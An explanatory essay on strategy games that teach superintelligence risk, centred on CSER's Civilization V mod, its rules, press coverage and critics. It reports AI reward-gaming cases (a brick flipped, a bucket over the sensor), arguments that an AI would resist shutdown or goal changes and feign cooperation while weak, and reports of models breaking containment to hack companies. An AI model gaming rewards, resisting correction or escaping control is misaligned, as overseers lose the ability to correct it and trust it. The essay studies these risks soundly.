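# Strategy games as a way to teach the risks of superintelligent AI

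## Superintelligence, takeover risk and strategy games

Players win strategy games mainly by planning and allocating resources over many decisions. Since 2018, researchers who study existential risk have worked with game designers to show through such games how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The risk in these games starts with superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain decisive power against human wishes, possibly killing everyone.

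The best-known example comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which released an add-on for the video game Civilization V in which superintelligence can win the game or destroy humanity. Such a game presents an argument through its rules. The argument has four steps.

### The takeover argument

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability.
2. Their goals may differ from the ones their makers intended.
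3. For a great many goals, resources and self-preservation are useful.
4. A system more capable than people, with a reason to resist them, could be hard to stop.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a fuller version of the argument in six premises. Its additions include the premise that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, called the figure highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone can therefore think each premise is more likely than not and still think the catastrophe probably won't happen. For example, six premises at 70% each give a probability of about 12%.

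**Exceeding human ability.** Carlsmith argues that AI could exceed human ability because the brain has physical limits. It fits inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor's clock runs about ten million times faster. Clock speed isn't thinking speed, so the comparison shows that there is room above the human level but not when anyone will reach it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points to critics, including Thorstad himself, who question whether anyone could build a system powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Researchers also disagree about timing. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 5.9% thought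 that superintelligence already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25.

By late 2026, a security model from OpenAI had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS (*Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). A mathematician at Anthropic believes that he and the company's Claude model have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, but *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams) describes the claim as unverified. Models' abilities are still uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test spanning eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering.

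**Unintended goals.** Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. If this claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is right, intelligence alone would not ensure that a system has decent goals. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a bad goal is in a system that people have trained with some care.

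Researchers study training failures, several of which Thorstad collects. In one, the designers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release. The system learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall, because the reward was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. In another, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them as fast as possible, and it stripped the forest when researchers moved it to a new environment.

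Thorstad doesn't think such cases support the argument much, because the systems in them are so simple. A modern language model understands instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical may not predict how it acts in the middle of a task. TVW, in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), mentions reports of leading models violating their instructions during testing and in some cases breaking out of containment to hack into real companies. Those incidents don't prove Thorstad wrong, because he grants that some misalignment will occur. He disputes that it will be bad enough for a system to accept disempowering humanity to achieve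 its goal.

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues in order to reach another goal, as a traveller buys a ticket to make a journey. Researchers call an instrumental goal convergent if it would help with almost any final goal, as acquiring resources and surviving are supposed to. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis explains this tendency without assuming a survival instinct. An agent that places no value on its own existence still has a reason to stay running if that makes its goal more likely to be achieved. For the same reason, it should be expected to resist changes to its goal.

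Giving an AI a modest goal doesn't obviously avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, as long as each count made it slightly more confident and it had no better use for the resources. But he adds that an agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if it has no easy way to get them or faces rivals of similar strength.

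Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise this mathematically in 2021, and Thorstad goes through their proof in detail. They define power, roughly, as the reward an agent could expect to collect from a given position if it acted as well as possible, averaged over the goals it might have. In one of their examples, an agent in a small virtual world can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more freedom of movement, or shut down for good. If the agent values shutdown at 3 and every other position at 2 or less, it will shut down. If that 3 is swapped with the value of a position in the right-hand room, the agent will go there instead. Across all the ways of shuffling the values among the positions, at least as many lead the agent to enter a room as to shut down, because the rooms contain more positions that could receive the high value.

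Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown position with a large network of harmless positions, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever. So either the danger has an easy fix, or counting shuffled goals is weak evidence of what a real agent would do. He also distinguishes between a thing being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too.

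Other philosophers take intermediate positions. J. Dmitri Gallow, as Thorstad reports him, agrees that a superintelligent agent may favour keeping its options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but doubts that it predicts much unless one already knows something about the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the kind of agent people worry about.

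Carlsmith argues that a takeover would be hard to stop because a capable AI system with a conflicting goal would work against the people trying to stop it. Contamination from a nuclear accident, by comparison, is difficult to clean up but doesn't actively hinder the cleanup. Bostrom adds that such a system might cooperate while cooperation served its goal and turn on people once it expected to do better without them, so its good behaviour while weak would offer limited reassurance.

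Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and, according to TVW, regards centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about takeover, told TVW that superintelligence built with today's methods would go "catastrophically wrong". These worries are compatible, since a person can fear both a dictator with AI and the AI itself. In the Cybernews survey, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all.

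### How a Civilization-type game works

Sid Meier's first Civilization appeared in 1991, and Firaxis Games released Civilization V in 2010. The player leads a people from prehistory into the near future on a map of hexagonal tiles. Each turn, the player moves settlers, workers and armies, decides what each city should build, chooses what to research and negotiates with other leaders. The rivals then do the same, and the game's date advances.

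The game centers on cities. A settler founds a city, which grows in population and produces buildings, soldiers, research, wealth and culture. A bigger city produces more research, which unlocks better buildings that make the city even more productive. An early lead therefore tends to widen.

In-game research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which inventions a player must discover before others. The game's designers choose this order. If they place a dangerous machine early in the tree and the means of controlling it late, they are making a claim about the world through the game's rules. Scholars of games call this kind of persuasion procedural rhetoric.

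Civilization V has several victory conditions, or ways to win. With its later expansions, a player can capture every civilization's original capital, launch a spaceship to colonize a nearby planet, win a diplomatic vote, or spread enough culture to become influential everywhere. If nobody has won by 2050, the highest score wins. Because there are several ways to win, a peaceful player can beat a warlike one, and a passive civilization will lose to an active one.

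The computer runs the other civilizations. It gives each leader a temperament, defined by 26 preferences on a ten-point scale covering things like expansion and military taste, and it plans at several levels, from moving a single unit to choosing how to win. Programmers also call this "AI", but it consists of routines for playing Civilization and has nothing to do with superintelligence. These opponents are also trying to win, so a player who spends turns on caution risks letting one of them finish first.

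A mod is a downloadable add-on that changes the rules or content of an existing video game. Mods appeal to a small research group because the game already has a map, rivals, a technology tree and an audience that knows how to play. The drawback is that the group also inherits the rest of the game, including its victory conditions.

### Teaching games, test environments and robot villains

AI and games meet in other ways that have little to do with teaching people about takeover.

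Researchers use games to test how AI programs behave as players. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Collecting keys also became a goal, so when its makers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. A teacher might use both examples to explain alignment, but the experiments provide evidence about software and didn't depend on anyone enjoying a game or changing their opinion after playing it.

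Designers of a teaching game hope to change what its human players understand. A game about AI risk can represent the takeover argument accurately and still teach nothing if players ignore the parts that matter. A game can also be effective at teaching players something false.

Many games merely have a robot villain, which the designers could swap for zombies without changing the rules. Films have made this picture so familiar that it affects how people read more serious attempts. In Quarter to Three's *This Civilization V mod is a product of the University of Cambridge*, which covered CSER's mod, the writer cited Skynet, the murderous computer of the Terminator films, and struggled to think of a benevolent one to set beside it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* instead passes on the Future of Life Institute's correction that the worry about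 advanced AI "isn’t malevolence but competence". Bostrom makes a related point with Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a giant insect would share the human artist's tastes. Imagining a robot that hates humanity is the same kind of mistake. The system in the takeover argument need not hate anyone, because the danger comes from people being in the way of its goal.

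Strategy games have some advantages for explaining the risks of superintelligent AI. The danger can arise from players' own choices about what to build, how fast to build it, and how much to spend on safety, while rivals press them to hurry. This resembles an AI race, in which each developer or state cuts safety work for fear that another will finish first. But over hundreds of turns, Civilization also rewards players for getting ahead, and they may come to treat superintelligence as one more prize to reach before their rivals. It is therefore unclear whether a game built on winning can teach people when to hold back.

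## The Superintelligence mod for Civilization V

In Superintelligence, CSER's mod for Civilization V, building a superintelligent AI is one way to win. AI research anywhere in the world also raises a number that all players share. If that number reaches 800 before anyone wins, every player loses.

### How the mod came about

Shahar Avin, then a postdoctoral researcher at CSER, managed the project, and Shai Shapira built the mod. Gamereactor's *Post-apocalyptic AI mod will wipe out humans in Civilization V* describes Shapira as an Israeli game developer. Since 2012, CSER's researchers had studied existential risks such as engineered pandemics and runaway climate change. According to The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*, they meant the mod partly as outreach and partly as a test of their own ideas.

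The mod was released in January 2018, according to *The creator of the Civilization V superintelligence mod on AI safety*, Rock, Paper, Shotgun's interview with Avin from 6 February 2018. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) dates the mod to 2017, which may be the year he and Shapira finished it. They also gave it to a closed group of testers. According to the abstract of a talk about the project, listed in the online directory Civic Tech Field Guide, the testers' responses were mixed and ideas about AI risk were difficult to make concrete in a game.

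CSER published two versions of the mod, one for the original Civilization V and one for Brave New World, a later expansion that reworks trade, diplomacy and culture. Both are free on the Steam Workshop, the mod-sharing section of the online games shop Steam. Valve (2012), the company behind Steam, had opened the Workshop to Civilization V in June 2012, so players could browse mods, rate them and subscribe to them. Anyone who owned the game could therefore try CSER's mod with little effort.

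Civilization V was seven years old by then, and Civilization VI had been out since 2016. Kotaku Australia thought the older game made sense for the project because it regularly had more people playing at once than its successor and had an extremely active modding community. In the statement CSER released with the mod, Avin explained the choice by praising the whole series for presenting complicated interlocking systems, including nuclear war and global warming. In the first Civilization, for example, pollution from any player's cities could warm the entire planet, so long-time players had already encountered a danger that one side could create for everyone.

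Avin also told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to test the centre's ideas in a "restricted yet rich world simulator". In Civilization, AI is one technology among dozens, and a player has to balance it with trade, diplomacy and war. Avin makes the same point in his 2024 chapter, which groups the mod with the space-empire game Stellaris as simulators that show players how AI interacts with everything else. A game about AI alone would be easier to follow, but fewer things would compete for players' attention.

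Some people thought Civilization was a poor choice. In a 2018 MetaFilter discussion, *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics*, one commenter objected that the technology tree makes every society advance through the same stages in the same order, and called this a nineteenth-century idea of progress. The objection matters because the mod's warning depends partly on the order in which its technologies arrive.

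### The rules

The mod replaces the spaceship victory with one based on AI research. The first civilization to accumulate the required number of AI research points wins. The game's other victory conditions still apply.

The new technologies come late in the technology tree. GameWatcher's *Cambridge researchers create Skynet within Civilization V* (2018) mentions one called Machine Learning. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* mentions another called Orthogonality Thesis, named after Bostrom's claim about intelligence and goals. Once a player has the required technology, cities can build AI research labs, which produce the points.

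Players can also build Deep Blue, named after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue is a wonder, a special building that only one civilization in the world can complete, and it boosts its owner's AI research. According to Gamereactor, the new technologies also strengthen a civilization's economy, so even a player with no interest in superintelligence has a reason to start researching AI.

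Every research lab on the map, whoever owns it, also adds to a risk counter called AI risk, which players can see. When the counter reaches 800, according to Rock Paper Shotgun, the game announces that a rogue AI has appeared somewhere in the world. Everyone loses immediately, including any player who pursued a cultural victory and never built a lab.

Reaching 800 always ends the game. Michael Cook, who created the game-designing program Angelina, criticized this certainty. Players also know the limit in advance, which Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer thought unrealistic.

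Safety labs slow the counter. A player can build them at home or pay city-states to build them. City-states are small computer-controlled powers, usually with a single city, that don't compete for victory. Paying them helps a player who has money but whose own cities are busy. Avin advises anyone who takes up AI to keep more safety research going than dangerous research. He calls spending on safety "in some sense altruistic", because a safety lab protects everyone on the map, including rivals who paid nothing towards it.

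Players reach the technology for AI research long before the technology for making it safe. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer considered this one of the more realistic parts of the mod, since AI safety advocates often make the same point about the real world. But the mod builds the delay into its technology tree, while outside the game it depends partly on how many people do safety work and who pays them. Players can't shorten the delay that way, though they can put off building research labs until safety labs are available. The reviewer did roughly that while well ahead of the computer's civilizations, but a player in a closer game would have to worry about rivals who didn't wait.

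Militarised AI, another late technology, gives its owner an advantage in war and adds significantly to the counter. Only the owner gets the advantage, but everyone shares the risk, which is the reverse of what happens with a safety lab.

According to the talk abstract in Civic Tech Field Guide, players can also negotiate AI treaties with other civilizations. Neither The Verge nor Rock Paper Shotgun mentions treaties. The feature may have been part of the version sent to testers, or the journalists may not have come across it.

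All of this happens near the end of a very long game. According to PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod*, the makers suggested starting in the modern era, which skips the earlier eras and gets players to the AI technologies much sooner. It should also make the contest closer, because nobody has had thousands of years to build up a lead.

### A game in numbers

Only the limit of 800 in this example comes from the mod. The other values are invented to show how the rules work together.

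Suppose the world has ten research labs. The player owns four, and three rivals own two each. Every turn, each lab gives its owner 1 research point and adds 1 to the risk counter. A civilization needs 400 points to win.

The player makes 4 points a turn and so needs 100 turns to win, but the counter rises by 10 a turn and reaches 800 on turn 80. Everyone loses, with the player 80 points short.

If the player has five safety labs, each of which reduces the counter's rise by 1 per turn, the counter climbs by 5 a turn and would not reach 800 until turn 160. The player wins on turn 100, when the counter is at 500. The rivals get the same extra time without building any labs.

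The table adds some variations, again with invented values. Unless the table says otherwise, all the buildings are there from the first turn.

| Situation | Counter's rise per turn | Counter reaches 800 | Player reaches 400 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety labs | 10 | Turn 80 | Turn 100 | Everyone loses |
| Five safety labs | 5 | Turn 160 | Turn 100 | Player wins |
| Five safety labs, working only after turn 50 | 10, then 5 | Turn 110 | Turn 100 | Player wins |
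| Five safety labs, working only after turn 70 | 10, then 5 | Turn 90 | Turn 100 | Everyone loses |
| Five more research labs, no safety labs | 15 | Turn 54 | Turn 45 | Player wins |
| One safety lab | 9 | Turn 89 | Turn 100 | Everyone loses |
| One safety lab, plus military AI that adds 2 per turn | 11 | Turn 73 | Turn 100 | Everyone loses |

Delay is risky because the safety labs in this example slow the counter but never lower it. If they start work after turn 50, the counter is already at 500, and it reaches 750 by the time the player wins. If they start after turn 60, the player's points and the risk counter both reach their limits on turn 100, and the outcome depends on which one the game checks first. If they start any later, everyone loses.

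The row with five more research labs is awkward for a game about AI safety. A player who uses the same five building slots for research labs owns nine of the world's fifteen labs and wins on turn 45, in less than half the time the careful player needs. Humanity survives even though nobody has built a safety lab.

If the world has R research labs and S safety labs, the counter fills after 800 / (R − S) turns. A player with r research labs reaches a target of T points after T / r turns, and wins if that comes first. With no safety labs, the player's share of the world's labs, r / R, must therefore be larger than T / 800. The reckless player has nine of the fifteen labs, or 60%, which is enough for any target below 480. The careful player, with four research labs and five safety labs, can collect 640 points before the counter fills. So if the target is between 480 and 640, the careful player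 wins, while the reckless one fills the counter first and everyone loses. If the target is below 480, both approaches win, but the reckless one wins sooner. Whether such a game rewards caution can therefore depend on two settings alone, the target and the counter's limit.

By the same formula, if all four civilizations signed a treaty to close half their labs, the counter would rise by 5 a turn and fill on turn 160 instead of turn 80. But the player, down to two labs, would need 200 turns to win, so everyone would still lose. Slowing everyone equally delays the disaster without preventing it, because the player's share of the world's research stays the same. The treaty does make each safety lab matter more, so the player needs two of them, rather than three, to win with turns to spare.

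### Safety between hostile neighbours

Avin told The Verge he was surprised to find, when he played, that AI risk becomes very difficult to manage if a player is stuck between two aggressive civilizations, because "your resources are devoted to fighting wars". Kotaku Australia repeated the remark and conceded that it might sound a bit obvious, but thought that hours of building and fighting in a Civilization game teach such lessons more deeply than a description can.

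Players face trade-offs because a city in Civilization V builds one thing at a time, so it can't build a safety lab while it trains soldiers. Gold spent on an army can't go to a city-state. Meanwhile, research labs all over the map keep adding to the counter.

In the example above, suppose the war leaves the player with one safety lab instead of five. The counter fills on turn 89 and everyone loses, including the attackers, who kept the player from building the labs that would have saved them. A desperate player might also turn to militarised AI. If that adds 2 to the counter each turn, the counter fills on turn 73, seven turns earlier than if nobody had pursued safety or military AI. A player who still has gold could use city-states to avoid losing. With two more safety labs there, the counter would not fill until turn 115, and the player would win on turn 100.

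War might sometimes lower the risk. Rock Paper Shotgun describes the counter as depending on the number of research labs across the map. If so, a player who captures a city and burns it down should slow the counter by removing the city's labs. But this option is for a player who is winning the war, and Avin was talking about one who is hemmed in.

Avin compared the problem to climate change, which he said also calls for altruism and strong international cooperation. Civilization already made soldiers compete with other projects for a city's time, and the mod's makers added safety labs to the list of projects. Under those rules, a war was bound to crowd out safety, so Avin's experience in the game isn't evidence that real governments at war would neglect AI safety. But it did show him a consequence of the makers' assumptions that he hadn't expected, even though he had managed the whole project.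 The Verge cautioned that Civilization V is not a serious research tool.

### The press at launch

The mod got a good deal of attention for a free add-on to an old game. Games sites covered it, as did The Verge and MIT Technology Review, and Iannaccone (2018) wrote about it in the Italian daily La Repubblica on 10 January. Much of the coverage drew on the same material, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how many journalists had played the mod. GameWatcher, PC Gamer, Kotaku Australia and Gamereactor all quoted the same statement by Avin on why games suit complex messages. PC Gamer and Kotaku's *Time to give Gandhi a rest* also reproduced the mod's Steam description, including its warning that too much uncontrolled AI research can destroy humanity.

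Several of them got the rules a little wrong. Gamereactor described the mod as adding an AI that helps the player manage the game, and said that neglecting it would bring defeat within a few weeks. PC Gamer wrote about humanity's reliance on "sentient beings", although the danger in the mod comes from uncontrolled research and doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. Iannaccone called the risk counter a countdown to AI taking over, but its pace isn't steady. It speeds up when anyone in the world builds another research lab and slows down when someone builds a safety lab.

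Small mistakes also spread. The Verge said Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1996, and so did Iannaccone, who quoted The Verge's interview. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov that year but lost the match, then won the rematch in 1997.

By the end of January the discussion had reached MetaFilter, where one reader complained that none of the linked articles described what the mod does. The reader guessed from screenshots, fairly accurately, that players weigh AI's short-term benefits against its long-term risks and can spend resources on safety labs to reduce the danger. They still wanted to hear from somebody who had played it through.

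## What the makers want players to learn, and how rules are meant to teach it

The people who make a game about superintelligence may want any of five results, and a game can produce one of them without the rest:

- Awareness: players find out that some researchers consider superintelligence a danger.
- Explanation: players understand why it might be one, well enough to say which step of the argument they doubt.
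- Concern: players worry about it more than they did, or want governments to give it more attention.
- Recruitment: a few players with useful skills start working on the problem.
- Testing: the makers learn something about their own ideas, either from building the game or from watching people play it.

These aims need different audiences and different measures of success. A news story about a game can raise awareness among people who never install it. Recruitment might succeed if three programmers out of fifty thousand players change careers. Explanation can succeed even if a player who fully understands the takeover argument ends up less worried than before. That result should satisfy a teacher, but it might disappoint a campaigner.

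### What CSER wanted from its mod

Avin told The Verge that the centre wanted to do outreach about superintelligence, "to get people with the right skillset interested", to grow the field of people who care about AI safety, and to test its own ideas.

In the announcement, CSER's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*, he also said he wanted players to experience the "complex tensions and difficult decisions" on the way to superintelligence. The abstract of his later talk, which appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*, gives the aim as making catastrophic AI risks concrete and putting people in a situation where they can grasp both the risks and the possible solutions. Both statements are about decisions on how much to spend on safety and what to do about rivals who spend less. He did not say in either that the game would explain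 why a superintelligence would harm anyone.

MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* reports that Avin knew the mod could perpetuate fears about AI, but argued that players also see "the range of tools at their disposal to mitigate it". He has a point, since a player who loses can start again and build safety labs sooner, whereas someone watching a Terminator film can't change what happens. But safety labs always work in the mod, and nobody knows how much real ones would reduce the risk. Because the mod makes both the catastrophe and the remedy certain, it could frighten players too much and also reassure them too much.

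Avin told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to test the centre's ideas in a simulated world and to see how players respond when they make the decisions themselves. The makers can test the ideas without recruiting players. To put a vague phrase like "investment in safety" into a game, they have to give it a price, a building time and an effect, and Avin noticed how badly war interferes with safety work while playing his own mod. To learn how players respond, the makers need to know what players did and why, and a closed group of testers gave them some of that information. According to Civic Tech Field Guide, the responses suggested that certain key features of the subject suit a video game, though the abstract doesn't name them.

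### Later projects and a more worried public

In 2018 the mod's makers could assume that most players had never taken the risk from superintelligent AI seriously. The Verge described superintelligence as the concern of a small number of AI experts and some louder public figures, and reported a consensus that existing AI was too crude to match a smart rat. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer told readers who found the mod's scenario unfeasible that they were the people CSER hoped to reach.

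Few people now need a game to learn that AI might be dangerous. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 57% rated its risks to society as high. But when Pew asked that 57% for their reasons, the most common answer was that AI would weaken people's skills and relationships. Someone can be worried about AI without knowing why it might escape human control. It has therefore become more useful for a new game to explain that risk, and less useful for it to raise awareness or concern.

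Some later projects explain the risks more directly. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ran a contest called Superintelligence Imagined for creative work that teaches people about superintelligence and its dangers. It accepted video games alongside films, websites and other formats. The grand prize went to Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, in which television writers have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next series and argue about whether the idea makes sense. A film can explain the takeover argument by having one character put it to another who doesn't believe it, which Civilization can't do because it has no character to raise objections.

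CivAI, which makes demonstrations of what AI can do, starts instead from the belief that just about everyone underestimates AI. Its voice game, *We Need to Talk*, lets people speak with AI characters. The players have already heard of AI, and the makers want to dispel their preconceptions, including the idea that these systems are toys.

People on forums have proposed other games, mostly without building them. *AI safety the hypothetical video game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes two games as models. In Brenda Romero's *Train*, players load figures into railway carriages and learn only later that the trains are going to a Nazi death camp. In Lucas Pope's *Papers, Please*, the player is a border inspector who has to decide whom to turn away and needs the wages to feed a family. Both games involve players in something wrong by giving them an ordinary task and a reason to do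 it well. A game about AI could do the same by making the player a developer with a deadline. The CSER mod gives players a similar temptation, but it displays the risk counter throughout, so players don't find out too late what they have been helping to cause.

Another forum proposal would add a mode to StarCraft, a fast online war game. A player who builds a supercomputer can press a button to summon a stronger player from a higher skill level. The newcomer may be a real ally or may win only if everyone else loses, and only the newcomer knows which. Building alignment research centres improves the odds of an ally. The proposer hoped that the mode would draw people to the subject and supply memorable stories of players who surround the newcomer's supercomputer with tanks and lose anyway. The proposer also pointed out that the rules wrongly make losing to a human rival as bad as losing to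 the newcomer. In reality, the proposer thought, almost any human victory would be far better than a hostile AI's.

The same person suggested a role-playing game, intended partly for testing, in which players play the AI. Players who tried hard to take over the world might find routes that researchers had missed, and watching AI researchers and policy staff play might help predict how they would behave in a real crisis.

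### Persuasion through rules

In *Persuasive Games* (2007), the game designer and scholar Ian Bogost set out the idea of procedural rhetoric, which is persuasion through rules and processes rather than speech, writing or images. One of his examples is *The McDonald's Videogame*, a satire by the Italian group Molleindustria. The player runs the whole business, from the pasture and the slaughterhouse to the restaurant and head office. Staying profitable honestly is hard, and the game offers shortcuts such as clearing rainforest for cattle and bribing officials. The player feels the pressure that the game attributes to the fast-food business, rather than reading about it in a pamphlet, and usually gives in.

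Bogost compares this with an enthymeme, an argument that leaves out a step for the listener to fill in. In a game, the player fills in the step by acting. A player of CSER's mod might build another research lab because a neighbour has just built one, and so supply the argument's missing explanation of why people race.

For such a game to teach players something true, four things have to hold:

1. The rules represent causes in the real world.
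2. Players work out the rules by playing.
3. They apply what they have worked out to the real world.
4. The rules are right about those causes.

A game can represent something without being accurate about it, though the two are easily confused. A model of the heavens with the Earth in the middle represents the planets but is wrong about how they move. This matters because a game can persuade people whether or not its rules are right. If players work out false rules and apply them to the world, they have learned something false, and the result is worse when the game teaches well.

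### What the mod's rules stand for

Most of the rules CSER's makers added do represent something, and it helps to write the claims out.

| Rule in the mod | Claim about the world | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every research lab adds to one shared counter | Any developer's work endangers everybody | Some AI research may add little or no danger |
| Safety labs slow the counter | Spending on safety reliably reduces the risk | Nobody knows how well safety research will work |
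| AI research comes before AI safety | People learn to build powerful AI before they learn to control it | The gap depends partly on what people choose to fund |
| The first to finish AI research wins | Whoever gets a controllable superintelligence first gains lasting power over everyone else | A rival might catch up, or several might finish together |
| Everyone loses at 800 | Beyond some point, catastrophe is certain | Researchers disagree about whether it is even likely |

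Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer accepted the claim about winning, provided the superintelligence can be controlled. The claim is less certain than the reviewer made it sound, because a lead of a few months might matter little unless AI improves itself very quickly.

The table has no rule for why AI would be dangerous. In the takeover argument, people give a system a goal they didn't intend, and the system then has reasons to acquire resources and resist interference. Players of the mod never choose a goal for an AI, see it misunderstand an instruction, or watch it acquire anything. Labs raise a counter, and the game ends when it reaches 800. If CSER had relabelled the counter "engineered virus risk" and turned the AI labs into biology labs, most of the rules could have stayed the same. The mod's procedural rhetoric is about sharing a danger with rivals, and CSER has to explain the danger itself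 in words.

This makes sense because a Civilization player governs a whole people over centuries, and a ruler in that position would see budgets, treaties and reports of risk, not a training run going wrong. The choice fits Avin's stated aim of letting players experience difficult decisions. It fits less well with the hope of bringing new people into AI safety, since the counter hides the part that most of the field's technical work addresses.

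### What players can work out

Players can easily infer the basic rules, since they can see the counter and watch what makes it rise. The lesson about temptation is harder to learn, because players are tempted only when the game is close.

Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer found Prince, the game's standard difficulty, a little too easy and the next level up far too hard. With a comfortable lead on Prince, the reviewer could wait for safety labs, wasn't tempted by militarised AI, and never ended up in the AI race that the rules provide for. The reviewer thought the choice would have been interesting if victory had been only just within reach. That balance is difficult to arrange in Civilization because an early lead tends to grow and the mod's additions all come near the end. Gizmodo acknowledged that Civilization's endgame can become a chore, but thought the mod might improve it.

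Two people can play the same mod and learn opposite lessons. Someone who wins comfortably may conclude that a sensible leader just waits for the safety labs, while someone surrounded by hostile neighbours, as Avin was, may conclude that good intentions achieve little without peace. The game theorist and designer Miguel Sicart argued more generally in *Against Procedurality* (2011) that people who look for a game's meaning in its rules leave out what players do with them.

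Experienced players may also treat the game as arithmetic. One participant in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics*, the MetaFilter discussion, complained that Civilization comes down to finding the value of each object and the quickest route to the end, which is good training for a factory manager. A player like that would understand the risk counter well enough to work out how many safety labs keep it below 800 until the turn they win, and would build exactly that many, perhaps without ever thinking about what the counter represents.

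### From the game to the world

Players evidently sort what they meet in Civilization into things that are true and things that are only there for play. In Civilization V, Gandhi is keen on nuclear weapons because the lead designer, Jon Shafer, gave him that preference as a joke, though Gizmodo attributed it to a bug. Players laugh at it and don't revise their opinion of the real Gandhi. But a participant in the MetaFilter discussion had learned from the series that there was once a huge Khmer empire.

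Players decide which rules to take seriously partly by relying on what they already know. Most know enough about Gandhi to get Civilization's joke about him, but few know enough about superintelligence to tell which of the mod's rules are claims, which are simplifications, and which are there to make it work within Civilization. Players who can't tell might reasonably judge the rules by the mod's maker, the University of Cambridge.

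### Michael Cook's objections

This bothered Michael Cook, the creator of Angelina, who replied to the mod in a January 2018 blog post called "Scientific Victory". Avin had said in CSER's announcement that games are "an excellent way to deliver a complex message to a wide audience". According to the extracts in the MetaFilter discussion, Cook's post was about why that is not always true.

Cook wrote that the mod might not have been a problem if somebody had made it in their spare time. But the names of CSER and Cambridge made it a publicity tool that carried "the weight of academic endorsement", and players might take its messages much more strongly. His example was the ending, in which a rogue AI always takes over the world unless players prevent it. He took the message to be that AI is fundamentally unsafe and that any experiment with it leads to the destruction of civilization. He also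 disliked the remedy, which requires players to build safety labs. He assumed CSER had modelled the labs on itself, and he thought the remedy amounted to recommending that technology become the "slave" of mankind. Rock Paper Shotgun quotes his conclusion that the mod felt "more like a branding activity for the lab" than an effort to inform the public.

His criticism extended beyond CSER to the AI community, which he said had long been bad at public communication because most people in it lose nothing by being imprecise and can even gain. A participant in the MetaFilter discussion quoted the passage, which apparently comes from the same post.

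Cook is right that luck plays no part in the ending, but he goes too far in saying that any experiment leads to destruction. In the invented example from the previous section, each lab adds 1 to the counter per turn, so a single lab running for all 500 turns of a standard game would bring it only to 500. Players are in danger when their world has many labs and little safety work. CSER described the mod the same way, saying that with too little investment in safety research, rogue superintelligence "can destroy humanity". The announcement's "can" makes destruction sound merely possible, but under the game's rule it is certain for anyone who plays badly enough.

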